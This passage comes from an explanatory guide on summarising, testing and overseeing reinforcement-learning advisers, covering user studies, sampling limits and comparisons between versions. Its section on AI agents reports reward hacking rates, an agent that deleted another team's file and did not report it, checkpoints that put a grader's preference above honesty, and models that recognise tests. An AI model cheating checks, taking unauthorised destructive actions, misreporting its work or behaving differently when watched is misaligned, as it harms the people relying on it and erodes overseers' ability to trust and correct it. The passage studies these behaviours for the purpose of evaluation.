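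3. **Choose the comparisons.** Run the rule against the full policy, a version lacking each condition, and a plain baseline such as always taking the most common action. Refit each reduced version to the same data. The baseline guards against easy successes: in one Pacman test in *ReShap*, the learned policy took the same action throughout, so every simplified version matched it.
4. **Compare choices in the same states.** Include rare states and late rounds, and report the largest disagreements as well as the average.
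5. **Compare results over whole sessions.** Assign new people or groups to the policies at random, and give everyone equally informative descriptions. As in the network game, count each group as one observation.
6. **Check the results against the margin.** Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that two policies count as equivalent at the usual 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin.

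Suppose a school compares a simple tutoring rule with a learned tutor and decides that a difference of up to 3 percentage points in test scores wouldn't matter. These are three possible results:

| Rule's score minus learned tutor's | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.5 to +0.5 | Equivalent |
| −1 | −4 to +2 | Unresolved |
| −1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | The rule is slightly worse, but not by enough to matter |

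Both limits matter if the school wants an explanation of the learned tutor. If it only wants a replacement, it can ignore the upper limit, because a rule that outperforms the tutor is welcome.

Showing equivalence can take a lot of data. If class averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the school would need about 190 classes per tutor to have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally good tutors are within 3 points of each other. With a margin of 6 points, it would need about 48.

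## Explaining an advisory system to the people it advises

Users of an advisory system mostly want to know whether to use it, whether to follow its current recommendation, and when to expect different advice. A summary can predict the policy's choices accurately and still give them little help with these questions.

A state-independent summary is most useful for deciding whether to use the system. A student who has a test tomorrow has good reason to avoid a tutor that gives nine-tenths of the weight to next week's problem, regardless of what it would recommend in particular cases. The summary is only a starting point for judging a single recommendation. If a system's advice is right 80% of the time, a user who knows nothing else can assume an 80% chance that today's advice is right, but the same figure applies to every other recommendation. Users can't learn from the summary when to expect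 different advice, because that requires at least one condition on the state.

### Following a particular recommendation

In an experiment on predicting incomes, a single overall figure did little to help people decide which recommendations to follow. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge from short profiles whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from an AI that was right in 80% of cases. The experiment tested how people use information about an adviser's reliability, but the adviser was an ordinary classifier rather than a reinforcement-learning policy.

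| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 78.0% |
| Profile and AI prediction | 79.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Profile, prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Profile, prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without a helper. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 80%.

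The overall accuracy summarises the helper's reliability independently of state, while the accuracy for similar people is a conditional summary. To calculate the conditional accuracy, the researchers trained a decision tree to find where the classifier made mistakes, then reported how often the classifier was right within each of the tree's groups.

People who saw the AI's overall accuracy as well as its predictions had about a third higher odds of following it than people who saw only the predictions. The increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, but it was statistically significant only for correct predictions. Showing either the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people made participants more selective. Each roughly doubled the odds of following a correct prediction. When the AI was wrong and the displayed figure was suitably low, the odds of following it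 fell by 39% with confidence and 45% with accuracy for similar people.

However, the researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a misleadingly high figure. For those mistakes, the odds of following the AI were 2.8 times as high with the confidence figure and 1.9 times as high with the figure for accuracy on similar people. More specific information can therefore do harm when it is wrong. The groups with a helper did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood it.

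### Deciding whether to use an adviser

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) studied how descriptions affect people's willingness to use an adviser. In an online game, 449 people ran a lemonade stand for 14 days and decided each day how many cups to make. From day 3, they could take an adviser's recommendation. The researchers scripted this advice, so the experiment didn't explain a reinforcement-learning policy. The recommendations were perfect until day 7, when the adviser recommended ten cups and nobody bought any. After that, they were accurate again.

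All participants got the same quality of advice, but the wording differed between five groups:

| Group | Description of the advice |
|---|---|
| Human expert | A human adviser's recommendation |
| No explanation | An algorithm's recommendation |
| Global explanation | An algorithm's recommendation, based on several years of data from lemonade stands |
| Features | The same, plus the player's previous sales and market demand |
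| Performance | The global explanation, plus "with 90 percent certainty" |

On day 3, 73% of the performance group took the advice, compared with an average of 57% in the other algorithm groups. By day 7, adoption had risen to 85.5% across all five groups, and the performance group no longer had an advantage. After the bad recommendation, adoption fell by 41% among people given no explanation, 21% in the performance group and 16% in the features group. The evidence that these two explanations reduced the drop is fairly weak, because both p-values were just below .05 and the researchers made many comparisons.

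The global explanation had no significant effect on initial adoption or on the fall after the failure. But when the adviser stopped being free, people who had any of the three explanations offered an average of 1.8 coins for its advice, compared with 1.0 for those with none. (A coin was worth two cents.)

The global explanation in this study described the adviser's data, not its recommendations. A state-independent summary of its actions would have been "recommends about five cups a day on average". None of the five descriptions would have helped a player predict the next recommendation. Differences in the quality of the advice can't explain the differences in adoption and payment, so a company could probably use similar wording to sell bad advice.

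### Showing where the advice would change

Users need to see what the system would recommend in other situations so that they know when to expect different advice. *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to show this for policies that work on a grid. In its main example, a program advises a taxi driver in a city divided into 20 × 20 cells. A neural network forecasts the number of ride requests in each cell, and a reinforcement-learning policy uses the forecasts to recommend where to drive next.

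The method produces a map in three steps:

1. Keep the forecasts and the number of available taxis fixed, and ask the policy what it would recommend if the taxi were in each of the other cells.
2. Draw an arrow in every cell for the recommended move. The arrow is darker where the gap between the best and worst Q-values, *I*(*g*), is larger.
3. Colour the cells by the balance of supply and demand. For a few cells along the recommended route, also list the factors that most influenced the forecast.

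The shade of the arrow in cell *g* is

$$\delta(g) = \frac{I(g) - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are over all cells on the current map. Every map therefore uses the full range of shades, even when the choice of move hardly matters anywhere. A dark arrow at noon might represent a smaller gap than a pale one at rush hour, which could mislead a driver who compares the two maps.

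The map is a conditional summary that varies only the taxi's location and holds everything else at its current value. It shows a driver what the advice would be three streets away, but not what it would be an hour later or if other taxis arrived. The program redraws the map at every step. Side-by-side maps from several typical times of day could help drivers see how the advice changes over a shift.

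Schleibaum and colleagues tested the method with 28 people, who each played 12 steps with these maps and 12 with a standard explanation. The standard explanation was five separate maps showing how much each input influenced the advice. Participants rated the new explanation higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trustworthiness, and took 27% less time to choose a move with it.

They also earned more on average, 98 points compared with 90. The abstract presents this as a significant improvement, but the p-value was .08, so the evidence is inconclusive. Every participant received an explanation, so the study can't show whether the maps were better than no explanation. Participants also weren't asked to predict the advice, although the arrows seem well suited to testing that.

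### Short tips from a learned policy

Another approach is to describe only the part of a policy that people most need to know. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a game in which players manage a virtual kitchen. The player assigns tasks to three workers, who have to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The workers differ in speed:

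| Worker | Steps to chop | Steps to cook | Steps to plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The researchers first recorded people playing without help and trained a policy to play well. They then considered simple rules for assigning a task to a worker and estimated how many steps each rule would have saved. For a tip ρ, the estimate is

$$\text{Gain}(\rho) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[Q(s_{i,t},\, a^{\rho}_{i,t}) - Q(s_{i,t},\, a_{i,t})\Big]$$

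Here *k* is the number of recorded games, *T* is the number of steps in a game, and *a* is what the player did. The term *a*<sup>ρ</sup> is the tip's action wherever the tip applies and the player's own action everywhere else. A tip scores well if players often act differently from it and do much worse as a result. The formula assumes that following the tip wouldn't much change which situations players meet.

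The researchers used games by the weakest quarter of players, although using everyone's games gave the same winning tips. They dropped rules that applied in fewer than 10% of states or disagreed with the learned policy more than half the time. They also merged rules about individual burgers into short instructions such as "server should cook twice".

With all three workers available, the winning tip was "chef should never plate". In the final round, 35% of people who saw it played perfectly, compared with 24% of those who had no tip.

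In a harder version, the chef left after two rounds. While the chef is there, the server should never cook, because cooking takes the server three times as long. Once the chef leaves, the server should cook two of the four burgers, because the sous-chef would need 32 steps to cook all four, but the server can cook two in 24 steps while the sous-chef cooks the others.

Players completed four rounds without the chef. The averages below are for the last round and come from the researchers' *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*:

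| Tip | How the researchers chose it | Average steps (best possible: 34) | Played perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.8 | Under 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | Most frequent difference from the best policy | 38.4 | Under 1% |
| "Server should cook once" | Earlier players' votes | 37.6 | Under 1% |
| "Server should cook twice" | Largest estimated gain | 37.1 | 19% |

Every game has four burgers, so the tip "server should cook twice" is an action share, equivalent to saying that the server does half the cooking. The tip "sous-chef should plate twice" describes the best policy's plating just as accurately, but people who saw it did worse than people who saw no tip. Bastani and colleagues think it drew attention to the end of the game rather than to cooking, the main problem. Players who saw the cooking tip often worked out the plating for themselves. The choice of action shares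 in a summary can therefore matter as much as their accuracy.

The results cover only 1,011 of the 1,965 people who started this version. The others failed attention checks, didn't finish a round in time or met other exclusion criteria, so the tips might work differently for less attentive or weaker players.

Players were slow to accept that the old strategy no longer worked. The researchers asked people who had played only with the chef to imagine the kitchen without one, and their most common advice was still that the server shouldn't cook. Even people who had just played four rounds without the chef most often recommended that the server cook once, and so did the best players among them.

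Everyone in the harder version knew that the chef's departure had changed the best strategy. This warning wasn't enough for players without a tip to find the new one. Players given the cooking tip were told what to change, but many ignored it at first because it seemed wrong. The proportion who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds.

In a follow-up with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues paid some players to follow the tip in the first two rounds without the chef. By the last round, their compliance was 18% higher than that of people who only saw the tip, but they finished just 0.4 steps sooner. Combining payment with a message that top players used the tip raised compliance by 13% and saved almost no time. Starting with "server should cook once" and then moving to "twice" didn't meaningfully improve compliance. The researchers suggest the intermediate step may have confused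 people.

### Three descriptions of a reversal

The kitchen tips were advice on how to act. People who use an advisory system also need to know what advice to expect, which is hard to explain when the advice reverses. Suppose an app helps students revise during a ten-week course that ends in an exam. Each day, it recommends either new material or practice. It recommends new material on 90% of days until five weeks before the exam, and on only 10% of days after that.

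Here are three possible explanations for students:

- **Bare average:** "The app recommends new material on half of all days and practice on the other half."
- **Average with a warning:** "The app recommends new material on half of all days and practice on the other half. This is an average, and the advice may change during the course."
- **Two-phase rule:** "For the first five weeks, the app recommends new material on about nine days in ten. After that, it recommends practice on about nine days in ten."

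The table shows how often a student would probably expect the app to recommend new material. The late starter begins using the app four weeks before the exam.

| | Week 2 | Week 8 | Late starter's first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the app does | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecast from the bare average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Forecast from the average with a warning | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Forecast from the two-phase rule | 90% | 10% | 90% |

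Students who see only the average expect a steady mixture. In week 2, they might think the app is ignoring practice, and in week 6, they might assume they caused the sudden change.

The warning makes students less surprised by a change, but they can't tell from it when the change will happen or in which direction. A student who gets a single practice day in week 2 might conclude that the change has already started.

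The two-phase rule gives correct forecasts for anyone who starts on time. But a late starter could easily read "the first five weeks" as their own first five weeks and expect new material when the app mostly recommends practice. A better version is "Until five weeks before your exam, the app recommends new material on about nine days in ten. After that, it recommends practice on about nine days in ten." To write this, the designers have to know that the app responds to the exam date, not to how long someone has used it. The earlier check that varies one input at a time can show this.

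### Testing whether users can predict the advice

The forecasts in the table are guesses about how students would read each explanation, and a prediction test would show whether they are right. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend testing what people can do with an explanation as well as asking for their opinions of it. One of their tests asks people to predict an agent's next action, and another asks what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For an advisory system, a test could work as follows:

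1. **Choose new situations.** Users shouldn't be able to copy the answers from examples in the explanation. In part of their study, Boggess and colleagues explained a failed task on one map and tested predictions on another.
2. **Include likely misreadings.** The late starter distinguishes students who think the app counts from their first day from those who know it counts back from the exam.
3. **Ask before and after the explanation.** Participants in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) predicted an agent's next move first without an explanation and then with one. A comparison group should answer twice without any explanation, since people may improve just by thinking again.
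4. **Ask for percentages if the policy is partly random.** "On how many days out of ten will the app recommend new material?" is a fairer question than asking about one particular day.
5. **Ask what would change the advice.** A student who understands the app should know that moving the exam back by a month could change today's recommendation.
6. **Check for easy guesses.** Someone who always answers "new material" will be right on 90% of days in the first half of the course, so the test needs questions about both halves.

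A simple score is the average squared difference between users' forecasts and the policy's actual probabilities:

$$\text{Error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat{p}_i - \pi(a \mid s_i)\big)^2$$

In this formula, *N* is the number of questions and p̂ is the user's forecast. With the forecasts in the table, the bare average has an error of 0.16 in all three situations. The two-phase rule has an error of 0 in weeks 2 and 8 but 0.64 for the late starter. Its average error is 0.21 if the three questions count equally, worse than the bare average's, because one confident mistake outweighs two correct forecasts. The two-phase rule does better than the bare average if late starters make up less than a quarter of the cases. The test should therefore report the error for each kind of situation, as well as an average weighted by how often users meet each one.

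Self-rated understanding is a poor substitute for such a test. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people four kinds of explanation for agents playing Ms. Pacman. For each agent, people chose which of four goals it was pursuing, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
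| Description and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation and how easy it was to identify the goal didn't correlate with their accuracy. When explanations described the next action, people who were more confident were less accurate.

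The results also show why test designers should look for shortcuts. People who saw expected rewards did much better when the agent's goal was to lose a life, getting 50.5% right. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it.

Researchers should measure how well people can predict the adviser separately from trust, satisfaction and compliance, since people may like an explanation, such as a written summary, without learning more from it. To compare explanations fairly, researchers should keep the adviser the same and change only the description. Both differed in the experiments by Koster and colleagues.

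For the revision app, researchers could ask students how much they trust it, have them rate the explanation, and count how often they follow the advice. They should count compliance with good and bad advice separately, as Behzad and colleagues did. A student who has already covered all the new material might predict the app's advice perfectly and still ignore most of it in the first five weeks, with good reason. Another student might follow every recommendation without being able to predict any of them.

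## Reporting to overseers and rechecking after an update

A student who uses the revision app needs to predict only their own advice, but an overseer is responsible for the advice everyone gets, including in situations too rare for most users to encounter. If an adviser makes a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 cases, someone who consults it 20 times has a 98% chance of never seeing one. An organisation that uses it to issue 100,000 recommendations a year will issue about 100 dangerous ones.

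Overseers also need to know whether the system treats groups of people unequally and what it might do in untested situations, but they can't learn any of this from an overall action share.

### What a clean sample leaves possible

Suppose experts check 1,000 randomly chosen recommendations and find nothing wrong. If the true rate of bad advice were 0.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of this result (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). By the usual 95% standard, the experts can rule out rates above about 0.3%, but not lower ones. In 100,000 recommendations, that leaves room for 300 bad ones. For *n* independent samples with no bad advice, the limit is

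$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Lowering the limit on the rate of bad recommendations to 10 in 100,000 takes about 30,000 samples with no bad ones. If the experts find one bad recommendation in 1,000 samples, the limit rises to about 0.47%.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent. If the 1,000 recommendations went to only 50 people, and a fault affects either all of a person's advice or none of it, the experts have effectively checked 50 cases and the limit is about 6%. The formula also assumes that the experts always recognise bad advice. If they miss half of it, the limit doubles.

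Random sampling is an inefficient way to test for a danger the overseer can name in advance. The fitness adviser from an earlier section should send users with chest pain to a doctor, but these users make up only 1% of visits, so a random sample of 1,000 visits contains about ten of them. Even if the adviser handles all ten correctly, it could be failing up to 26% of such users. Testing 300 chest-pain cases without a failure lowers that limit to 1%, or 10 in 100,000 visits overall. The overseer still needs the random sample, because the targeted test doesn't measure bad advice to other users.

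### Groups and untested situations

A tutor that gives hints after 50% of wrong answers overall might give them after 52% of wrong answers from fluent readers but only 32% of those from students still learning the language, if the learners give a tenth of all wrong answers. This difference doesn't prove that the tutor treats similar students differently. Tutor A, for example, follows the same rule in the strong class and the weaker one, but its share of hints differs between them. An overseer should therefore compare the groups within the same state as well as overall.

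Even when groups get equal shares of hints, language learners may also benefit less if the hints are hard to read. Some unequal treatment is deliberate, as when Buçinca and colleagues trained policies to support people differently according to their need for cognition. The overseer then has to judge whether the reason justifies the difference.

Small groups need their own samples. If 100 of the 1,000 checked recommendations went to language learners and the check found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for that group is about 3%, ten times the overall limit.

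These limits apply only to the situations that the sample represents. For example, the taxi policies of Gross and colleagues behaved identically until they had to complete more jobs than in the original test. Designers can record the range of each input in the test data and have the system pass any case outside those ranges to a person. This catches a 90-year-old user if nobody in the test was over 70, but it misses an unusual combination of values that are each within range.

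### Behaviour rates for AI agents

Companies face the same problem on a larger scale when they choose a language model to work as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks by itself. These models are policies too, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, and people often summarise them with an average rate.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks by cheating instead of doing the task properly, in 20 models. The reward hacking rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

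Differences as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% are informative, but a company can't treat the figures as forecasts for its own work. An average of 4% could come from an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose tasks resemble that one scenario would see cheating constantly. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps, but it keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't fully check how closely the scenarios match their own tasks.

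The rate also doesn't measure how much damage the cheating does. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

Faisal reports five runs for each variant of a scenario and a margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If all five runs of a single variant were clean, the true rate for that variant could still be as high as 45%. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) illustrates what five runs can and can't establish. Hoang asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability", and it used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own thinking, Astra used a chess program in none of five games. The first result implies a rate of at least 86%, so the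 definition almost certainly made a difference, but the new rate could still be far from zero.

Every such figure also depends on how reliably cheating is detected. The UK's AI Security Institute calls its own cheating rates lower bounds, because the language model that reviews the runs can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise presents its figures as what its tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reduces the problem by planting shortcuts in tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. The resulting rate is dependable for the planted shortcuts, but agents might also cheat in other ways.

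Reports from real use avoid artificial scenarios, but they usually don't include the total number of runs. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents and classifies 3.4% of them as severe. Nobody knows how many runs were uneventful, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave.

A cheating rate measured in agents working alone may not apply to teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and when that cheat was labelled "accepted", 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A useful summary of these agents' preferences would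 have to be conditional on what their teammates have done.

### What successive training stages favour

Averages can also track how one model changes during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model follows the automated grader that scores its work or the people it works for. When the grader rewards what those people want, both goals produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell them apart.

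The researchers therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to complete a task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

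| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 32% |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 48% |

The separate columns show that the late checkpoint's honesty had come to depend mostly on what the documents said, while the averages suggest just a moderate rise in promise-breaking. By the measure used earlier, averaging over the two sets of documents loses 0.02 bits for the early checkpoint and 0.50 bits for the late one.

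Højmark and colleagues also computed a broader average over 14 coding evaluations, using harmless matters of style such as single or double quotation marks. For each style they measured how much more often a copy used it when the grader, and not the users or developers, supposedly preferred it. They expressed the gap in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move:

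$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers it}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader opposes it})$$

*R* is the rate at which the copy used the style. The average gap grew over the training run, while the gaps for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little.

This average gives equal weight to 14 evaluations, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. It covers coding tasks and intermediate checkpoints, so it isn't a rate of dishonesty for the finished o3 or for conversations with users. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims similarly, describing reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input.

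### When a model recognises a test

If a policy receives anything that distinguishes a test from real use, that information is part of its state, so a test shows only what the policy does in test-like states. If a thousand tests show no unwanted behaviour, they put an upper limit of 0.3% on its rate in tests but none on its rate in real use.

Language models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues give hand-picked examples of models treating a conflict between the grader and the users or developers as a test, and then siding against the grader. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception in AI systems, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests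 may look harmless in evaluations and act differently afterwards.

Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their checkpoints instead of stating them in the instructions, partly to avoid such reactions. Looking only at runs in which the model doesn't mention a test doesn't fully solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which a monitor of a model's internal activity found signs of awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

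An overseer can reduce the gap between test results and real use by sampling real interactions, with suitable privacy protection, and comparing their rates with the test rates. A simple tutor whose state is "stuck" or "close" cannot recognise a test, but test students may still differ from real ones.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

Each of these figures describes one version of a system. After retraining, comparing the old summary with a new one can miss the change entirely. Replacing Tutor A with Tutor B, for example, would leave the share of hints unchanged. It is safer to give both versions the same states and count how often they choose differently. Tutors A and B would differ in 100% of them. If two versions make the same choice in all of 3,000 independently sampled states, they could still disagree in up to 0.1% of cases.

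When there are many disagreements, someone has to choose which ones to show the overseer. *I Don't Think So* presents an algorithm for this, called DISAGREEMENTS:

1. Run one version in a simulation and, in every state, check what the other would do.
2. When they disagree, let the second version follow its own choice for a few steps. Record both paths, then return it to the point of disagreement and continue.
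3. Repeat with the roles reversed, because the version in control determines which states come up.
4. Rank the disagreements by importance and show the top five as paired clips, leaving out those that overlap too much.

HIGHLIGHTS selects clips separately for each version, so it may show high-stakes moments in which both versions do the same thing. In user studies with a simulated highway and the game Frogger, people were better at identifying the superior agent from clips in which the agents chose different actions than from HIGHLIGHTS clips.

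The importance score compares the states that the two versions reach, *s*₁ and *s*₂:

$$I = \left|V(s_1) - V(s_2)\right|, \qquad V(s) = V_1(s) + V_2(s)$$

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two versions' estimates of how good a state is, rescaled to be comparable. Looking a few steps ahead filters out trivial disagreements, such as whether to overtake a car on the left or the right when both lead to the same place.

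The score works well when both versions agree on which outcome is better, but it can fail when retraining has changed the policy's goals. Suppose the old version values its own end state at 0.9 and the new version's at 0.4, while the new version values its own at 0.9 and the old version's at 0.4. Each state has a total of 1.3, so the importance is zero, even though the versions rank the two states in opposite order. An overseer who suspects a change of goals could instead calculate the gap between the values each version gives the two states, and rank disagreements by the larger gap, which is 0.5 here.

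### Describing only what changed

A written report on an update could be shorter if it described only what changed from the old version. Such *contrastive* explanations describe a policy by how it differs from one the reader already knows. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether contrastive explanations make a policy easier to predict.

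Participants first memorised how a character called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up in the lower half, down in the upper half, and stays still if blocked. Participants then used decision trees to predict another agent's moves. A complete tree had an action at the end of every branch, while a contrastive tree had "same as Alice" at the end of some branches. Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones had nine or ten.

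| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster answers | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference |

The contrastive trees were never significantly better, even when they were about half the size. Accuracy was between 72% and 92% for every type of tree, with no significant differences. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing practice questions, so the results come from people who were fairly comfortable with decision trees.

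The explanation was shorter, but readers had to remember Alice's rule, which may have cancelled the benefit. An overseer who has worked with the old version for a year might find its rule easier to remember, and a list of three changes to a tree with 1,000 branches would save far more reading. The experiment tested neither case, so until someone does, it makes sense to put the full new summary first and the list of changes after it.

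### Judging whether an update helped

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people can tell if an update has improved a policy. Their 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system picked the policy that best matched them from a set trained in advance. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. What they saw next depended on their group:

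| Group | People | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message that the agent had changed, with no choice about accepting it |
| Same board | 62 | Both versions on the board where they had given corrections |
| Random board | 76 | Both versions on a randomly chosen board |
| Contrast board | 73 | Both versions on a board where their scores differed most |

The last three groups could accept or reject the update. In the notice-only group, 35% of updates did not raise the agent's average score over 18 boards, so accepting every update would often have been a mistake.

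When an update failed to raise the average score, 72.7% of choices in the contrast group were correct, compared with 42.0% in the same-board group. Seeing the same board was better for judging improvement on that board, but it was a poor guide to performance elsewhere, because an agent can fix the mistake that someone corrected and get worse in other places.

Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. The contrast group delegated most often, but the difference was statistically significant only against the random-board group (p = .02, compared with .068 for same-board and .078 for notice-only). People in the contrast group who delegated also had better agents than those who didn't (p = .006), which wasn't true in the other groups. This is stronger evidence of good judgement than the delegation rate, since more delegation isn't always better.

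People's satisfaction with the explanations again did not match how well they understood them. They gave the explanations similar overall ratings, and felt that the same board showed the effect of their corrections more clearly.

Finding the contrast board requires scoring both versions, which was easy in a game with fixed points. For a medical or educational adviser, people may disagree about what the right score is. A single board with an extreme difference can also favour the version that is worse on average. An overseer should therefore see several large differences in both directions, along with the average result over a fixed set of cases.

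### A one-page report

The template below combines these checks, with invented entries for the revision app. If nobody has done a check, its entry should say "not done". After an update, the designers should run the old and new versions on the stored test cases, attach the most important disagreements and fill in the template again.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Name, training date, and whether it learns during use | Version 3, trained in July, fixed during use |
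| States sampled | Source, number, independence and range of inputs | One random day from each of 1,000 students, 0 to 70 days before the exam |
| State weighting | Whether each state counts equally or by visits | By visits last term |
| Conditions kept | The summary and its conditions | New material on 90% of days until five weeks before the exam, then on 10% |
| Loss | Bits lost with and without the conditions, and the worst cases | 0.57 bits without the condition, 0.04 with it; worst for students who have finished all the material |
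| Harm and groups | Bad advice found, with limits overall and for the smallest group | None in 1,000 (limit 0.3%); none in 100 for students with dyslexia (limit 3%) |
| Time check | Whether the advice changes, and what causes it | Changes with the exam date, not with time since joining |
| Substitution test | The rule's results against the policy's, with a margin chosen in advance | Rule 1 point lower in exam scores, 90% interval −2.5 to +0.5, margin 3; 240 classes each |
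| Expiry | Events and a date that end the report's validity | Any new version, a course longer than ten weeks, or 30 June |
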